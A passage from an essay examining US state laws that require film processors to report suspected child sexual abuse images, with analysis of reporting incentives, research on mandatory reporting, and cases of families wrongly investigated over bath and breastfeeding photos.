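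Adobe had also left the feature out of Photoshop's instructions, at the banks' request. The feature became public only when a customer asked on a support forum why the $649 program behaved strangely with a picture of a $20 bill. Security expert Bruce Schneier told CBS News that it was a great system and that he could think of no ill effects, but Sheldon's case, reported the same month, was one. Gene Spafford, another security expert, told CBS that Adobe should have informed its customers prominently. He was right, because a warning on the box would at least have let designers choose another program.

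### A clerk's guess and a machine's rule

Watson could not have predicted what the manager in Michigan would "feel" about his mother's picture, and another manager might have printed it. A banknote detector is much more consistent. But Watson could explain who had taken the pictures, and a clerk with some discretion could have believed him. Sheldon had a letter from the bank that issued the notes, which was better evidence than any customer at a photo counter had, but the software had no way to take it into account.

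Walmart was also under more pressure to relent than Adobe, because customers it turned away could go elsewhere. One reader wrote to Boing Boing to recommend Costco, which printed professional-looking pictures without fuss. Photoshop was the industry standard, at least one rival program also blocked banknotes, and the few people who occasionally need a picture of money are not much business for Adobe to lose. *Photoshop refuses to open an image that shows money in it* (Ripps, 2025) recounts how, in December 2025, a photographer could not open his picture of a receipt with some cash beside it. He quoted the federal rule and asked how opening a picture could break it. Adobe's representative did not answer the question, but said that central banks had requested the feature.

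Still, being stopped by the detector has limited consequences. The system does not track what people do with their computers, according to the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Ripps lost some time and perhaps a picture, but he did not have to explain himself to the police.

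## The laws that made film processors report

Police might question parents whose film worried a photo lab, and from the 1980s several American states made it a crime for the lab not to report its suspicions. The states had created a similar duty for doctors in the 1960s and then extended it to teachers, social workers and others who deal with children. The law punishes these workers, known as mandated reporters, if they don't report child abuse they suspect through their work. Film processors were an odd addition because they rarely meet the child.

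Missouri passed its law in 1984, Oregon and South Carolina in 1987, and Iowa in 1989. California's duty to report is part of its 1980 Child Abuse and Neglect Reporting Act. The laws differ a good deal in what a clerk must report and to whom.

### California, and the clerk who tells the manager

The fullest instructions are in *California Assembly Bill AB1713* (2012). A film processor must report any image that shows a child under 16 "engaged in an act of sexual conduct". Most of the acts the bill lists are unmistakable. The last is exhibition of the genitals or rectal area "for the purpose of sexual stimulation of the viewer", which requires the clerk to work out from a picture why somebody took it. The processor must telephone the police immediately, or as soon as practicable, and send a written report with a copy of the picture within 36 hours. Anyone who fails to report faces up to six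 months in jail, a $1,000 fine or both. That fine was nearly three weeks' pay for a typical machine operator in 2002.

The act "strongly encouraged" employers to train their mandated reporters, but those without training still had to report. A clerk could not fulfill the duty by telling a manager, so CVS's rule that technicians should alert the store manager would not have been enough in California unless somebody then called the police. North Carolina General Statutes' *Film and photographic print processor or computer technician to report film*, a 2007 law, instead lets an employee report to a person the employer has chosen, who must then pass the report on.

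California's rule protects children when a manager is reluctant to upset a good customer. North Carolina's rule makes it more likely that someone experienced will look at the picture before the police do. California's act allows internal procedures, so a shop there can still arrange a second look, but the manager may not stop a clerk who is still suspicious from reporting, or punish any clerk who reports.

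The 2012 act also changed who counts as a film processor. The old definition covered people who developed film or made prints from negatives and slides. The new one adds anyone who "prepares, publishes, produces, develops, duplicates, or prints" a representation of information, data or an image for pay. Its examples include photocopies, floppy disks and computer-generated images, so it covers copy shop employees. Only work for public agencies is exempt. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 653* (2025) repeats the definition. Read literally, it might even cover a company that charges for AI-generated pictures, though legislators are unlikely to have had that in mind in 2012, and online companies have a separate federal duty to report the CSAM they find.

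### Iowa's exception for nudity

Iowa's law is the only one in the group that forbids film processors to report certain pictures. The Iowa Code's *Obscenity* chapter requires a processor who sees a picture of a minor in a "prohibited sexual act" to report it to the county attorney, the local prosecutor. But the processor "shall not report" pictures involving "mere nudity".

This would have spared most of the 12 innocent customers in the earlier example of 1,000 envelopes. It also lets a nervous clerk start from the simple principle that a child's nudity in a photo is not by itself evidence of a crime.

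The exception has a limit, however, because the list of prohibited acts includes nudity "for the purpose of arousing or satisfying the sexual desires" of a viewer. Iowa's clerks, like California's, therefore have to judge whether the purpose was sexual. The pose, the framing or the other pictures on the roll may suggest an answer, but a photograph seldom settles the question. The exception still shifts the burden, because an Iowa clerk needs some reason beyond the nudity to think the purpose was sexual.

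The Iowa Code's *Commercial film and photographic print processor reports of depictions of minors* makes violating the section a simple misdemeanour, the state's lowest grade of crime. The same section bans reporting mere nudity, so on a literal reading, a clerk who sends the prosecutor a picture of a toddler in the bath commits the same offence as one who ignores abuse. No sensible prosecutor would charge the over-anxious clerk, but the other laws don't even imply a penalty for reporting too much.

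Iowa also states that processors need not review every picture, and their duty covers only what they know of or observe. Oregon has a similar clause, under which nobody has to "search for prohibited materials". These clauses suit the pace of minilab work. They also protect customers, because a duty to search would have made processors examine private pictures for the state, not just report what they happened to see. Such a duty would also raise a constitutional problem, because the Fourth Amendment restricts searches that the government compels private businesses to carry out.

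The drawback is that a lab can reduce its legal risk by looking at customers' photos less. If a firm automates its printing and never opens an envelope, it won't see anything it has to report.

### Adults in Arizona, and film sent by post

Arizona's reporting law is the broadest and has the harshest penalty. Under the section of the Arizona Revised Statutes titled *Duty to report; classification*, anyone who is asked to photograph, develop or duplicate material depicting "sexual activity" must immediately report the request to a city or county peace officer. The section contains no reference to age. The state's definition of sexual activity depends on "patently offensive" representations, a phrase from the Supreme Court's test for obscenity, so a picture of two consenting adults can qualify if it is explicit enough. Under Arizona's wording, Alex Yi, the Los Angeles shop owner who refused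 customers' more explicit pictures of themselves, would have had to report some of those requests to the police. Knowingly failing to report is a class 6 felony in Arizona, while in the other states failing to report is a misdemeanour.

Arizona's police probably did not want a report on every married couple whose photos fell under the law. A law this broad leaves the decision to clerks and officers, who have to guess which parts anyone intends to enforce.

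South Carolina's law is narrower but also relies on the processor's judgment of how a picture looks. South Carolina Code's *Film processor or computer technician to report film or computer images* covers a child who is under 18 "or appearing to be" under 18, and includes a "sexually explicit posture" as well as sexual conduct. A picture of a 19-year-old woman who looks younger could therefore lead to a report. The processor must give the customer's name and address to the police in the place "from which the film was originally forwarded". That wording suits 1987, when a plant might develop film mailed from several states away and its local police could have done little about a customer in another state.

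The section sets no penalty, but South Carolina also lists film processors in its general reporting law. A leaflet for them from the Children's Law Center at the University of South Carolina gives the maximum penalty for not reporting as a $500 fine, six months in prison or both. It also says that "you are not accusing anyone of anything", only asking for an investigation. The clerk intends no accusation, but a family will feel accused when officers come to ask about its photographs.

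Oregon rewrote its law in 2011. The earlier law covered people who processed pictures "either commercially or privately" and required them to report to the police, according to the Oregon Legislature's *Relating to reporting child pornography*. The current text, Oregon Revised Statutes' *Failure to report child pornography*, applies to processors and computer technicians who reasonably believe they have seen a child in sexually explicit conduct. They may report to the police, the state's human services department or the CyberTipline, which mostly receives reports from online companies. Missouri has also extended its reporting duty to computer repairers and internet providers, and Missouri Revised Statutes' *Failure to report child pornography* allows reports to any law enforcement agency.

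Congress added a federal duty to report in the Victims of Child Abuse Act of 1990. It applies to film processors, among other professions, but only on federal land or in a federal facility, such as a photo counter on an army base. Under the U.S. Code's *Child abuse reporting*, they must report when they learn of "facts that give reason to suspect" that a child has suffered abuse. They do not need to know who the child is, according to an opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. This matters in a photo lab, where a processor may not be able to identify a child in a picture.

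Even people who wrote about the federal duty to report misunderstood its scope. The Badger Herald (2003), a student newspaper in Wisconsin, said the 1990 act covered any commercial photo-lab processor. A drugstore on an ordinary shopping street does not have that duty, although the federal crimes of distributing and possessing CSAM still apply there.

| Law | What a processor must report | Age of the person shown | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty for silence | Protection for the reporter |
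|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | An image of sexual conduct that the processor knows of or observes | Under 16 | By phone immediately or as soon as practicable; in writing within 36 hours | Police | Six months, $1,000 or both | Complete, for mandated reporters |
| Iowa | The same, but not "mere nudity" | Under 18 | Immediately or as soon as possible | County attorney | Simple misdemeanour | None in the section |
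| Oregon | A recording reasonably believed to show explicit conduct | A child | None stated | CyberTipline, human services or police | Class A misdemeanour | For good-faith reports |
| Arizona | A request to develop or copy "sexual activity" | No limit stated | Immediately | City or county peace officer | Class 6 felony | None in the section |
| Missouri | An image of sexual conduct that the processor knows of or observes | Under 18 | Immediately or as soon as practical | Any law enforcement agency | Class B misdemeanour | None in the section |
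| South Carolina | Sexual conduct, performance or an explicit posture | Under 18, or looks it | None stated | Police where the film came from | $500, six months or both | No civil liability |
| Federal act | Facts that give reason to suspect abuse, on federal premises | A child | As soon as possible | Local police or child protection | Misdemeanour | For good-faith reports |

A film processor in Missouri must report a picture of a 17-year-old that shows sexual conduct, but California's clause on film processors does not require a processor there to report the same picture.

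### What immunity does to a clerk's decision

Reporting immunity is legal protection from being sued over a report that turns out to be mistaken. California gives mandated reporters the strongest version. Under California Penal Code section 11172, they are not liable for any report that the act requires or authorises, whereas a member of the public can lose protection by making a knowingly false or reckless report. The legislature recognised that customers might sue anyway, so it lets a mandated reporter who defeats such a suit claim up to $50,000 in legal fees from the state, and it lets courts award fees to a film processor who faces a frivolous one.

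Arizona's protection is weaker and comes from the state's general child-abuse law, *Duty to report abuse, physical injury, neglect and denial or deprivation*, in the Arizona Revised Statutes. The law does not list film processors as mandated reporters, but it allows anyone to report and protects those who do unless they act with malice. An Arizona family later sued Walmart over a report about their pictures. The law covers only reports about children, so it does not protect a clerk who reports two adults.

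A little algebra shows why immunity matters so much. Suppose a clerk thinks there is a probability *p* that a picture shows abuse. Let *L* be the clerk's own loss from wrongly staying silent, such as a fine, and *C* the clerk's own loss from reporting an innocent customer, such as a lawsuit. Staying silent costs the clerk *pL* on average, and reporting costs (1 − *p*)*C*. Reporting is the cheaper choice when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to:

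*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If *L* is California's $1,000 fine, a clerk without immunity might put the cost of a wrong report at $4,000, mostly for a lawyer. The clerk then reports only when the chance that the picture is illegal exceeds 4,000 / 5,000, or 80 per cent. With immunity, the cost might fall to $50 for an unpleasant hour or two, which lowers the threshold to 50 / 1,050, or just under 5 per cent. The clerk is then better off reporting even a picture that is nearly twenty times as likely to be innocent as illegal.

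*C* leaves out the family's loss from a needless investigation, and *L* leaves out the child's loss from continued abuse, though the family and the child have the most to lose. If missing a case of abuse is nine times as bad as investigating an innocent family, the right threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 per cent. On these invented numbers, the clerk without immunity reports far too little and the clerk with it reports somewhat too much. That is a reasonable case for immunity, but it depends on the nine-to-one ratio, which in turn depends on how bad an investigation is. The threshold should be low if police start by phoning the child's doctor, and a good deal higher if they start by taking the children away.

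The calculation also assumes that a clerk who stays silent will be caught. Suppose the authorities find out and prosecute one time in a hundred. The expected fine is then $10, and even with immunity the threshold goes back up to 50 / 60, or 83 per cent. Immunity pushes the threshold towards zero only if *C* becomes small compared with *L*. In practice, conscience probably keeps *L* large, since few people could comfortably hand over such pictures and forget about the child. A clerk who feels that way would want to report without any threat of a fine, so most of the law's effect on that clerk comes from immunity.

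### Do wider duties find more abuse?

If mandatory reporting lowers people's threshold for reporting, it should produce more reports, with a smaller share of them confirmed. Douglas Besharov, the first director of the US National Center on Child Abuse and Neglect, argued in *"Doing Something" About Child Abuse* (1985) that this had happened across the country. He put the share of unfounded reports at about 35 per cent in 1975 and about 65 per cent a decade later. He argued that needless investigations hurt families and took caseworkers away from children in real danger.

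The sociologist David Finkelhor replied in *Is Child Abuse Overreported?* (1990) that confirmed cases had also risen, and that the authorities still never learned of many abused children. A report labeled unfounded may still be correct, since investigators may lack the evidence to confirm it.

A clearer test came in 2009, when Western Australia began requiring doctors, nurses, midwives, teachers and police officers to report suspected child sexual abuse. Ben Mathews and colleagues compared the three years before the law with the four years after it in *Impact of a new mandatory reporting law on reporting and identification of child sexual abuse* (2016). The average number of reports a year from these professions rose from 662 to 2,448, investigations from 451 to 1,363, and confirmed cases from 160 to 327.

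Both sides of the American argument can find support in those figures. As Besharov would have expected, the share of reports that led to a confirmed case fell from 24 per cent to 13 per cent. But the state was confirming twice as many cases of sexual abuse, which is what Finkelhor would have hoped for. There were 912 more investigations a year and 167 more confirmed cases, so each additional confirmed case came with between four and five additional investigations that confirmed nothing. Most people would probably accept that trade-off for sexual abuse, provided the investigators were careful. It would have been worse if the authorities had not screened out more than 1,000 reports a year without investigating them.

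A comparison of American states is less encouraging. Some states require every adult to report suspected abuse, while others require only certain professions to do so. In *Universal Mandatory Reporting Policies and the Odds of Identifying Child Physical Abuse* (2017), Grace Ho, Deborah Gross and Amie Bettencourt found that states with the universal duty had no higher rate of confirmed physical abuse, and that a report there was less likely to be confirmed. States differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a change within one state. Still, the two results are compatible. Western Australia placed its duty on people who know children and have some training, and extending a duty to everybody else may mostly add reports that are not confirmed.

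Film processors fit neither group well. They know nothing about the family and have little training, which should make their reports worse than a teacher's. But a teacher usually has only a bruise or a remark as evidence, while a photograph of abuse is direct evidence. A clerk's reports are therefore likely to be very good when the picture shows a sexual act and poor when it shows only a naked child, which supports drawing the line roughly where Iowa did.

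The duty to report also missed offenders who took precautions. *Child Pornography*, a study for the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (Klain, Davies and Hicks, 2001), noted that homemade collections might not need outside developing and might include instant photographs and videotapes. The people who still brought film to a counter were careless or reckless offenders and a great many parents with nothing to hide. As cautious offenders stopped using photo labs, the share of reports that identified real offenders must have fallen.

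### Jock Sturges, 1990

The purpose of a picture, which matters under California's law, is especially hard to judge when the photographer is an artist. Jock Sturges, who lived in San Francisco, made nude portraits of naturist families, including their children. After a processing lab reported some of his film to the police, FBI agents and San Francisco police searched his studio in April 1990 and took prints, negatives and equipment. In 1991 a federal grand jury declined to indict him.

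A lab worker decides whether a picture is suspicious enough to report, usually with only the picture to go on, while grand jurors decide whether there is probable cause to charge somebody, and can hear witnesses and take months. Both could have followed their rules correctly and still reached opposite results, so the grand jury's decision does not by itself make the lab's report unreasonable. But Sturges spent more than a year under investigation, and the lab's immunity did nothing to make up for that.

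A lab could have learned a lot about a photographer's purpose from an exhibition, a book contract or a parent's written consent, though none of these proves that a picture is lawful. A lab that serves professionals can ask about such things before it reports a photographer. It also has a commercial reason to ask, because immunity from lawsuits doesn't stop photographers from taking their film to a competitor. A supermarket loses little when one family takes its business elsewhere.

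### What the shops told their staff

Shops had their own rules, which were often looser than the law. One person interviewed by The Badger Herald said that printers who took offence at "questionable" photos could decline to print them. At a Target store in Columbus, Ohio, employees were to bring anything "questionable" to a supervisor, who would call the police. The same word could therefore lead to a refusal or a police report, depending on the shop. "Questionable" is also vaguer than the definitions in most of the statutes. An employee who had never read the law could easily take it to include a picture of a child in the bath, which Iowa's processors are not allowed to report.

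Nobody knows how often that happened, because police forces and chains kept no figures on how many reports came from photo labs or how many of the reported customers had done nothing wrong. The cases on record are mostly those that reached a court or a newspaper. If an officer looked at a few prints, saw a toddler in a paddling pool and went back to the station, there was little record of the visit, and the parents had good reason not to tell a reporter about it.

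## Families prosecuted over their own photographs: Ohio 1999 and Texas 2002

In two cases that reached the courts, a photo lab reported a family's pictures, a grand jury indicted the parents, and the prosecutor later agreed to drop the charges. Several officials handled each case after the lab's report, and most of them relied on the same few photographs.

### Oberlin: from the drugstore to the grand jury

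Cynthia Stewart, a school bus driver in Oberlin, Ohio, photographed her daughter almost every day, and by the time the girl was eight, Stewart had at least 35,000 pictures. In the summer of 1999 she took some of the girl in the bath, rinsing herself with a hand-held shower head. Stewart left the film at a local drugstore, which sent it to a Fuji laboratory in Mansfield. Technicians there alerted the Mansfield police, who forwarded the pictures to the Oberlin police, according to CityBeat's *A Snapshot of What Freedom Is and Isn't*. Burgess reported in *Felony Charge Stirs Vigorous Alumni Support* that Stewart had handed in ten rolls and got nine back.

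The technicians had only the film to judge by, and their employer required them to report suspicious pictures, according to The Nation's *Prosecuting Innocence*. (Stewart's partner, David Perrotta, worked for the magazine.) The Oberlin officer who first handled the referral thought the pictures were "over the line", and Gregory White, the county prosecutor, later called them "well over the line". Both men could have learned far more than the technicians, because Stewart was well known in a town of about 8,000 and her home was full of photographs. But the county investigated little and went to a grand jury without contacting the lawyers Stewart had consulted, according to PBS NewsHour's *Questions of Photographic Propriety in 'Framing Innocence'* (2010).

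The grand jury indicted her on two felony counts: illegal use of a minor in nudity-oriented material, and pandering sexually oriented material involving a minor. Each carried up to eight years in prison. The first law's wording covered nearly any nude picture of a child, and its exceptions did not mention family albums. Ohio's courts had narrowed it to pictures that were lewd or focused graphically on the genitals, but a prosecutor did not have to tell the grand jurors about this limit, so they may have applied a broader rule than a trial court would have. The ACLU (2000), a civil-liberties group, argued in a brief that the law was too vague to use against parents in this way.

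Stewart's innocent explanation was that her daughter had rinsed herself with the shower head since the age of three while the bath drained, according to court papers cited in Associated Press' *Snapshots or porn?*. But under the prosecutor's reading of the law, Stewart's reasons for taking the pictures didn't matter, nor did the fact that she had never distributed them. The only test was whether someone with "average sex instincts" might interpret the pictures as sexual, according to Chapter 16's *Seeing Evil Where There is None*.

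For months the prosecutor's office also refused to make prints for the defence. An assistant prosecutor explained that Ohio was "not in the business of reproducing child pornography", assuming what the trial was supposed to decide. Limiting copies of such pictures makes sense, because each copy of an abusive one harms the child again, but a lawyer can hardly answer a claim about a child's expression without seeing the picture.

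### The guardian and the magistrate

The county's child-services agency brought a separate case, alleging that the girl was an abused child. The defence subpoenaed about 30 local people, who saw the photographs before the hearing. One of them was Powell, a poet and neighbour who later wrote a book about the case. According to Powell, none of the group thought the photographs obscene, although some would not have taken such pictures themselves. These were defence witnesses, so their agreement is not very surprising.

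The opinion of the girl's guardian ad litem, whose job was to represent the child's interests, carries more weight. She was a fundamentalist Christian who campaigned against child pornography. She questioned people around town and spent time with the family before going to the police station and insisting on seeing the photographs. She concluded that they showed a girl taking a bath, and became the family's strongest advocate. Powell, who told this story to PBS NewsHour, was on Stewart's side, but the guardian's background makes it hard to dismiss the guardian as a sympathiser.

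Most of the 30 witnesses never testified. The prosecutor argued that other people's opinions were irrelevant because the girl was legally an abused child if the magistrate could see the pictures as obscene. In February 2000 the court found that she was not abused but was "dependent", a category for children whose circumstances justify the state taking over their guardianship. Viera (2000), in *Stewart Accused of Child Porn*, reported that the agency wanted to supervise the family, not take custody.

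### The town and the settlement

More than 1,000 people signed petitions for Stewart, and between 200 and 300 held a candlelight vigil. Her defence fund collected over $30,000, with help from people in dozens of states. Supporters tied up officials' phone lines, and courthouse workers privately advised them on how to press the prosecutor. Some residents disagreed. One told the Associated Press that an eight-year-old "should not have her picture taken in the bathtub". A parent can reasonably hold that view, but it doesn't justify a prison sentence.

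White met a delegation from the town, and the two sides reached an agreement in April 2000. Stewart described the terms in a letter in Oberlin Alumni Magazine, *Photographer's Felony Case is Settled*. She agreed to attend six months of counselling, let the prosecutor destroy two photographs, and state publicly that those two could be interpreted as "sexually oriented", but she did not have to say she had intended them that way. The prosecutor would drop the charges when she finished the counselling in September, according to News On 6's *Mother accused of taking lewd pictures agrees to counseling* (2000). The deal also spared her daughter, who was first on the prosecution's witness list, from testifying.

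Stewart had conceded very little by agreeing that some people could interpret the pictures as sexual, since some plainly did. But the case had taken a year and a half and cost the family $40,000, according to *Intimate Revolutions* (Powell, 2010). Stewart had been on unpaid leave from her job, and children had taunted her daughter at school. Stewart and Perrotta later separated, and Powell blamed the case. The daughter, by then at university, said her nightmares had stopped once the town came out in support of her mother.

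### Richardson: nine pictures from four rolls

In the autumn of 2002, Johnny Fernandez joined his girlfriend, Jacqueline Mercado, in Richardson, Texas. Mercado had been a nurse in Peru and was working nights cleaning a Walmart. The couple photographed their reunion, their son's first birthday and a trip to a playground with him and Mercado's four-year-old from an earlier marriage. They also took a few pictures of the boys at bath time and one of the baby at Mercado's breast. The baby had stopped breastfeeding, but Fernandez had missed that stage and the couple wanted a memento.

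Mercado took four rolls of film to an Eckerd drugstore. According to the Dallas Observer's *1-Hour Arrest*, a technician thought some of the pictures "suspicious" and called the police, as Texas law required. Officers came that afternoon. Mercado told one of them that she had always taken nude pictures of her children and that this was not unusual in Peru. A police spokesman later justified the investigation by saying, "If you saw the photos, you'd know what I mean."

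In his report to the state's child protection agency, the detective expressed concern about nine pictures. He did not mention the others, such as those of five children at a birthday party. In four of the nine, Mercado was covering her bare chest with her forearm, which the detective described as "touching her breast". He noted that the older boy was touching his genital area in two pictures. The boy had a rash, and his mother showed the police his prescription medicine.

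Five days after police went to the drugstore, two detectives and a child-welfare investigator searched the couple's room, including their photo albums, and found nothing incriminating. This was the first real check on the technician's suspicion, and it should have made officials less suspicious. The agency took both children the same day because a supervisor had decided from the photographs alone that they could not stay. In December the parents agreed to let the boys live with Mercado's former husband. The couple could visit the boys but not be alone with them.

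In January 2003 a grand jury indicted both parents over the breastfeeding picture alone. The charge, "sexual performance of a child", carries up to 20 years in prison. One of the couple's lawyers wanted Mercado to explain the picture to the grand jurors, but said that "they didn't want to hear from her". The child protection agency then featured the indictment prominently in its reports. A psychologist hired by the state recorded no evidence of sexual deviancy in either parent, yet recommended lie-detector tests, partly because Fernandez seemed too anxious to make a good impression, as most fathers trying to get their sons back probably would.

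Another of the couple's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, and attached a print of Jan van Eyck's *Lucca Madonna*, a fifteenth-century painting of Mary nursing Jesus. The motion was still pending in late March when the newspaper asked the district attorney, Bill Hill, about the case. A week later he ordered his staff to drop the charges. An assistant had told him the motion would probably succeed, so the newspaper's questions may only have made him act sooner. Hill called the case "weak" but said "the system worked".

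The children were still not home when the story appeared in April. Afterwards, the state returned the baby, who had been away for about five months, and dropped its demand for lie-detector tests, according to the Dallas Observer's *Touching a Nerve*. The older boy stayed with his father, and the parents faced a private custody dispute. Their lawyer said no official had apologised.

### Why more reviewers did not help

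While the state was still asking for the lie-detector tests, its lawyer in the custody case pointed out that the store clerk, the police, the grand jury and others had all taken issue with the photographs. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had all reacted to the same pictures, and everyone after the clerk knew that somebody had already found them alarming.

Suppose a lab flags 16 customers, four abusers and 12 innocent people, as in the earlier example of 1,000 envelopes. Three officials then review the cases in turn and never clear an abuser. If each official learns something new, such as what the family doctor knows or what is on the rest of the roll, each might clear three-quarters of the remaining innocent families. If all three look at the same prints and apply the same standard, the first official clears nine families and the others clear nobody, because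 the other three families' pictures look just as bad the second and third time.

| Stage | Innocent families left if each official learns something new | Precision | Innocent families left if all see the same prints | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the lab | 12 | 25% | 12 | 25% |
| After the first official | 3 | 57% | 3 | 57% |
| After the second | 0.75 on average | 84% | 3 | 57% |
| After the third | 0.19 on average | 96% | 3 | 57% |

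In both versions, a judge would see a case that had passed three reviews. Real officials fall somewhere between the two versions, and those in Richardson were close to the second.

As in the case of the photographer Jock Sturges, the lab and the grand jury had different questions to answer. Neither had to decide whether anyone was guilty, so each could honestly pass the case on. The mistake was to treat those limited decisions as findings that the parents had done something wrong. Even as he dropped the case, Hill said he saw why the grand jury had found probable cause.

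Seeing the rest of the film can change the outcome. In a Utah case described in ABA Journal's *Caution*, a Walgreens technician reported a picture of a man kissing a naked baby. The authorities arrested both parents, removed the child and deported the father. Prosecutors later said that the picture, viewed with about 30 others from the same session, showed a proud father, and they dropped the charges. Somebody could have looked at the other photographs before the arrests.

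Officials with a duty only to the children also disagreed with the police. In Richardson, the lawyer the family court had appointed for the two boys thought they should go home, much as the guardian in Oberlin had sided with Stewart. The guardian had begun with the family, while the police and prosecutors had begun by looking for a crime in the photographs.

### A camping trip in Georgia

In Georgia, two families were investigated but never charged. Shortly before Thanksgiving 2004, the fathers took their five children camping in a state park with a disposable camera. One of them later wrote about what followed in Salon's *They called me a child pornographer*. The pictures included his three-year-old going into the lake without clothes and his eight-year-old son drying his underwear over the campfire. The other father's wife left the camera at an Eckerd in Savannah, and two police officers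 met her when she came to collect the prints.

The lab clerk told her that the film also showed a child drinking beer and another whose head seemed to have been cut off. The first picture was actually of a girl carrying a broken beer bottle that she planned to use in a home-made xylophone. In the second, the child's head was outside the frame. One officer said that he had camped as a boy and did not find the pictures offensive, but that the police would have to investigate because Eckerd had called and the pictures showed nudity and alcohol.

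The police sent six of the pictures to the state's child-welfare agency and kept the rest of the roll, so the caseworker, who had never been camping, had no pictures of the trip as a whole. Over several weeks the suspicion changed from child pornography to sexual exploitation and then, according to the father, to letting children stand too near a campfire. The caseworker interviewed the children and asked for the names of relatives, employers and teachers who could vouch for the parents. She then closed the case as unsubstantiated. The family's lawyer said that the agency would keep a record of the accusation for three years and that it would stay on the children's own records until they were 21.

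The father's account is one-sided, and the police would not discuss his case. But if he remembered the officer's words correctly, the most experienced person at the drugstore thought the pictures were harmless and passed them on anyway. Douglas Besharov, the former federal official who thought Americans reported too much abuse, suggested to Salon that the law should protect people who decide in good faith that a case is not abuse. This is sensible because an officer risks little by referring a harmless case to another agency, but may have to answer for what happens to the child after closing a case wrongly.

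### Looking at children as an abuser would

In *Is This Child Pornography?*, James Kincaid (2000), a professor of English, argued that the trouble began with the law, which makes a photograph's legality depend on things outside the frame, namely the photographer's intention and the viewer's reaction. To decide whether a picture is legal, he wrote, the viewer is "encouraged to fantasize an action." Something like this happened in Oberlin, where prosecutors looked at a child rinsing herself and inferred a sexual act.

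The legal scholar Amy Adler made the argument in more detail. Adler (2001), in *The Perverse Law of Child Pornography*, examined a six-part test that many American courts use, from a 1986 case called *United States v. Dost*. It asks:

1. whether the picture focuses on the child's genital area;
2. whether the setting is sexually suggestive;
3. whether the pose or clothing is unnatural for the child's age;
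4. whether the child is partly or fully undressed;
5. whether the child appears coy or sexually willing;
6. whether the photographer designed the picture to arouse the viewer.

An appeals court took the viewer in the last question to be the photographer or "like-minded pedophiles", so a judge or juror applying the test must imagine how such a person would see the child. Adler thought this habit had spread well beyond the courts. In 1999 Calvin Klein advertised children's underwear with a photograph of two small boys jumping on a sofa. After critics called it pornographic, Adler looked at the picture again and noticed that she was examining it for the details they had complained about.

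Other people had similar experiences. Powell was certain of Stewart's innocence, but when she imagined a stranger looking at one of the bath pictures, it briefly seemed sexual to her too. The father in Georgia began to worry about where he put his hands when he hugged his children. These are only anecdotes, but they support Adler's claim that an accusation can change how people see an innocent picture.

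Adler also suggested that by making pictures of children taboo, the law might increase some people's desire for them. Her support for this is much weaker. She drew on Freud, the philosopher Michel Foucault and the commercial success of an earlier, more provocative Calvin Klein campaign, which provide little evidence about what makes people abuse children. She acknowledged that the law's benefits might outweigh its harms.

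Sometimes a court does have to consider how an abuser would see a picture. In *United States v. Knox*, which Adler discusses, the defendant had bought videotapes of clothed girls for sexual stimulation. It would be hard to write a law that covered those tapes and spared a family's beach pictures without asking what each was for. According to NYU Law's *Amy Adler discusses her legal scholarship in interdisciplinary forum*, Adler urged federal prosecutors to concentrate on the many images of clear sexual abuse and leave alone cases "on the margins". Her advice does not depend on resolving how the law should treat a picture's purpose.

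### What police and investigators answered

Some parents do abuse their children, and a baby cannot tell anyone. If there are no injuries and no witnesses, a photograph may be the only evidence. Lieutenant Bill Walsh, who ran the Dallas police section for crimes against children, told the Dallas Observer that each year his department made several important cases after calls from photo labs and computer repair shops. In Savannah, a former head of the unit that handled child pornography said reports from labs had led to a number of important convictions.

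Walsh thought detectives could usually tell abuse from family pictures at once, because "child porn usually isn't subtle". He wanted them to consider the circumstances of each picture, and said a photograph of a mother breastfeeding would not much concern his department. So although he valued reports from photo labs, he would probably have closed the Mercado case on the first day. His defence of the labs is persuasive, but it doesn't extend to how the police and prosecutors in the neighbouring suburb handled the report.

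Readers who replied to Kincaid made a stronger case for investigating pictures that look innocent. In Salon's *Letters to the editor* (2000), a woman whose "uncle" had abused her for years wondered how much sooner the abuse might have ended if a lab had reported a suspicious roll. She did not say whether he had ever taken pictures of her. Another reader pointed out that abusers collect ordinary nude pictures of children, and argued that only a trained investigator who interviews the adult and the child can tell whether abuse has occurred.

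An interview would at least add new information, but it can also upset a child whose family has done nothing wrong. A parent wrote to the same page three days after sheriff's officers had brought in some family pictures. Detectives and child-protection workers had questioned the parent's five-year-old daughter in a private room at school, without any adult she knew. They decided the pictures were innocent but kept the prints and negatives, and the parent could not find out what they had asked her.

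## The Demaree family and Walmart: who answers for a mistaken report

Lisa and A.J. Demaree of Peoria, Arizona, lost custody of their three daughters for a month over photos they had brought to Walmart. They then sued Walmart, the detective, the city, the state and two social workers. State and federal judges spent much of the next decade deciding whether any of the defendants were liable.

### A holiday weekend in 2008

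The Demarees had photographed their daughters, aged five, four and one and a half, on a trip to San Diego. On 29 August 2008, A.J. Demaree left the camera's memory stick at a Walmart for printing. It held 144 family photographs, according to ABC News' *Couple Sues Walmart for Calling Cops Over Bath Time Photos* (2009). Eight of them shocked the employee who developed them, and the store called the police. Some of the eight showed the girls in the bath, and one showed them lying on a towel afterwards.

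*Demaree v. Pederson*, a 2018 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Arizona, gives the fullest account of the next day. Detective John Krause took photocopies of the suspect pictures to the family's home. The father told him that the towel picture would not go in an album and that he would never share it. He and his wife had wanted something to look back on years later. Detectives then took the girls for interviews and medical examinations. The physical examinations were normal, and Child Protective Services, the state agency, told the police to return the girls to their parents. Meanwhile, officers with a warrant searched the house and seized the family's cameras, phones, computers, films and tapes.

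As the search was ending, Laura Pederson, an investigator at the same agency, called one of the officers and then drove to the house. Krause told her he expected felony charges against both parents. She decided to take the girls away that night without a court order, and her supervisor, Amy Van Ness, agreed. The custody form had a box for sexual conduct with a child. Pederson left it blank, checked "other", and wrote that the parents had taken "sexually explicit pictures of all three children". The two older girls went to one foster home and the youngest to another. Two days later Pederson moved all three to their grandparents' home, where they stayed for about a month.

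The agency had thus reversed its own decision within a day. Pederson had looked at black-and-white copies of the pictures and had heard Krause wrongly predict charges. According to Courthouse News, a county judge reunited the family after finding that the pictures were not pornographic. Nobody ever charged or arrested either parent, so ABC News' *Bath Time Photos Prompt Child Porn Allegations* (2009) is wrong to report that a judge threw out charges.

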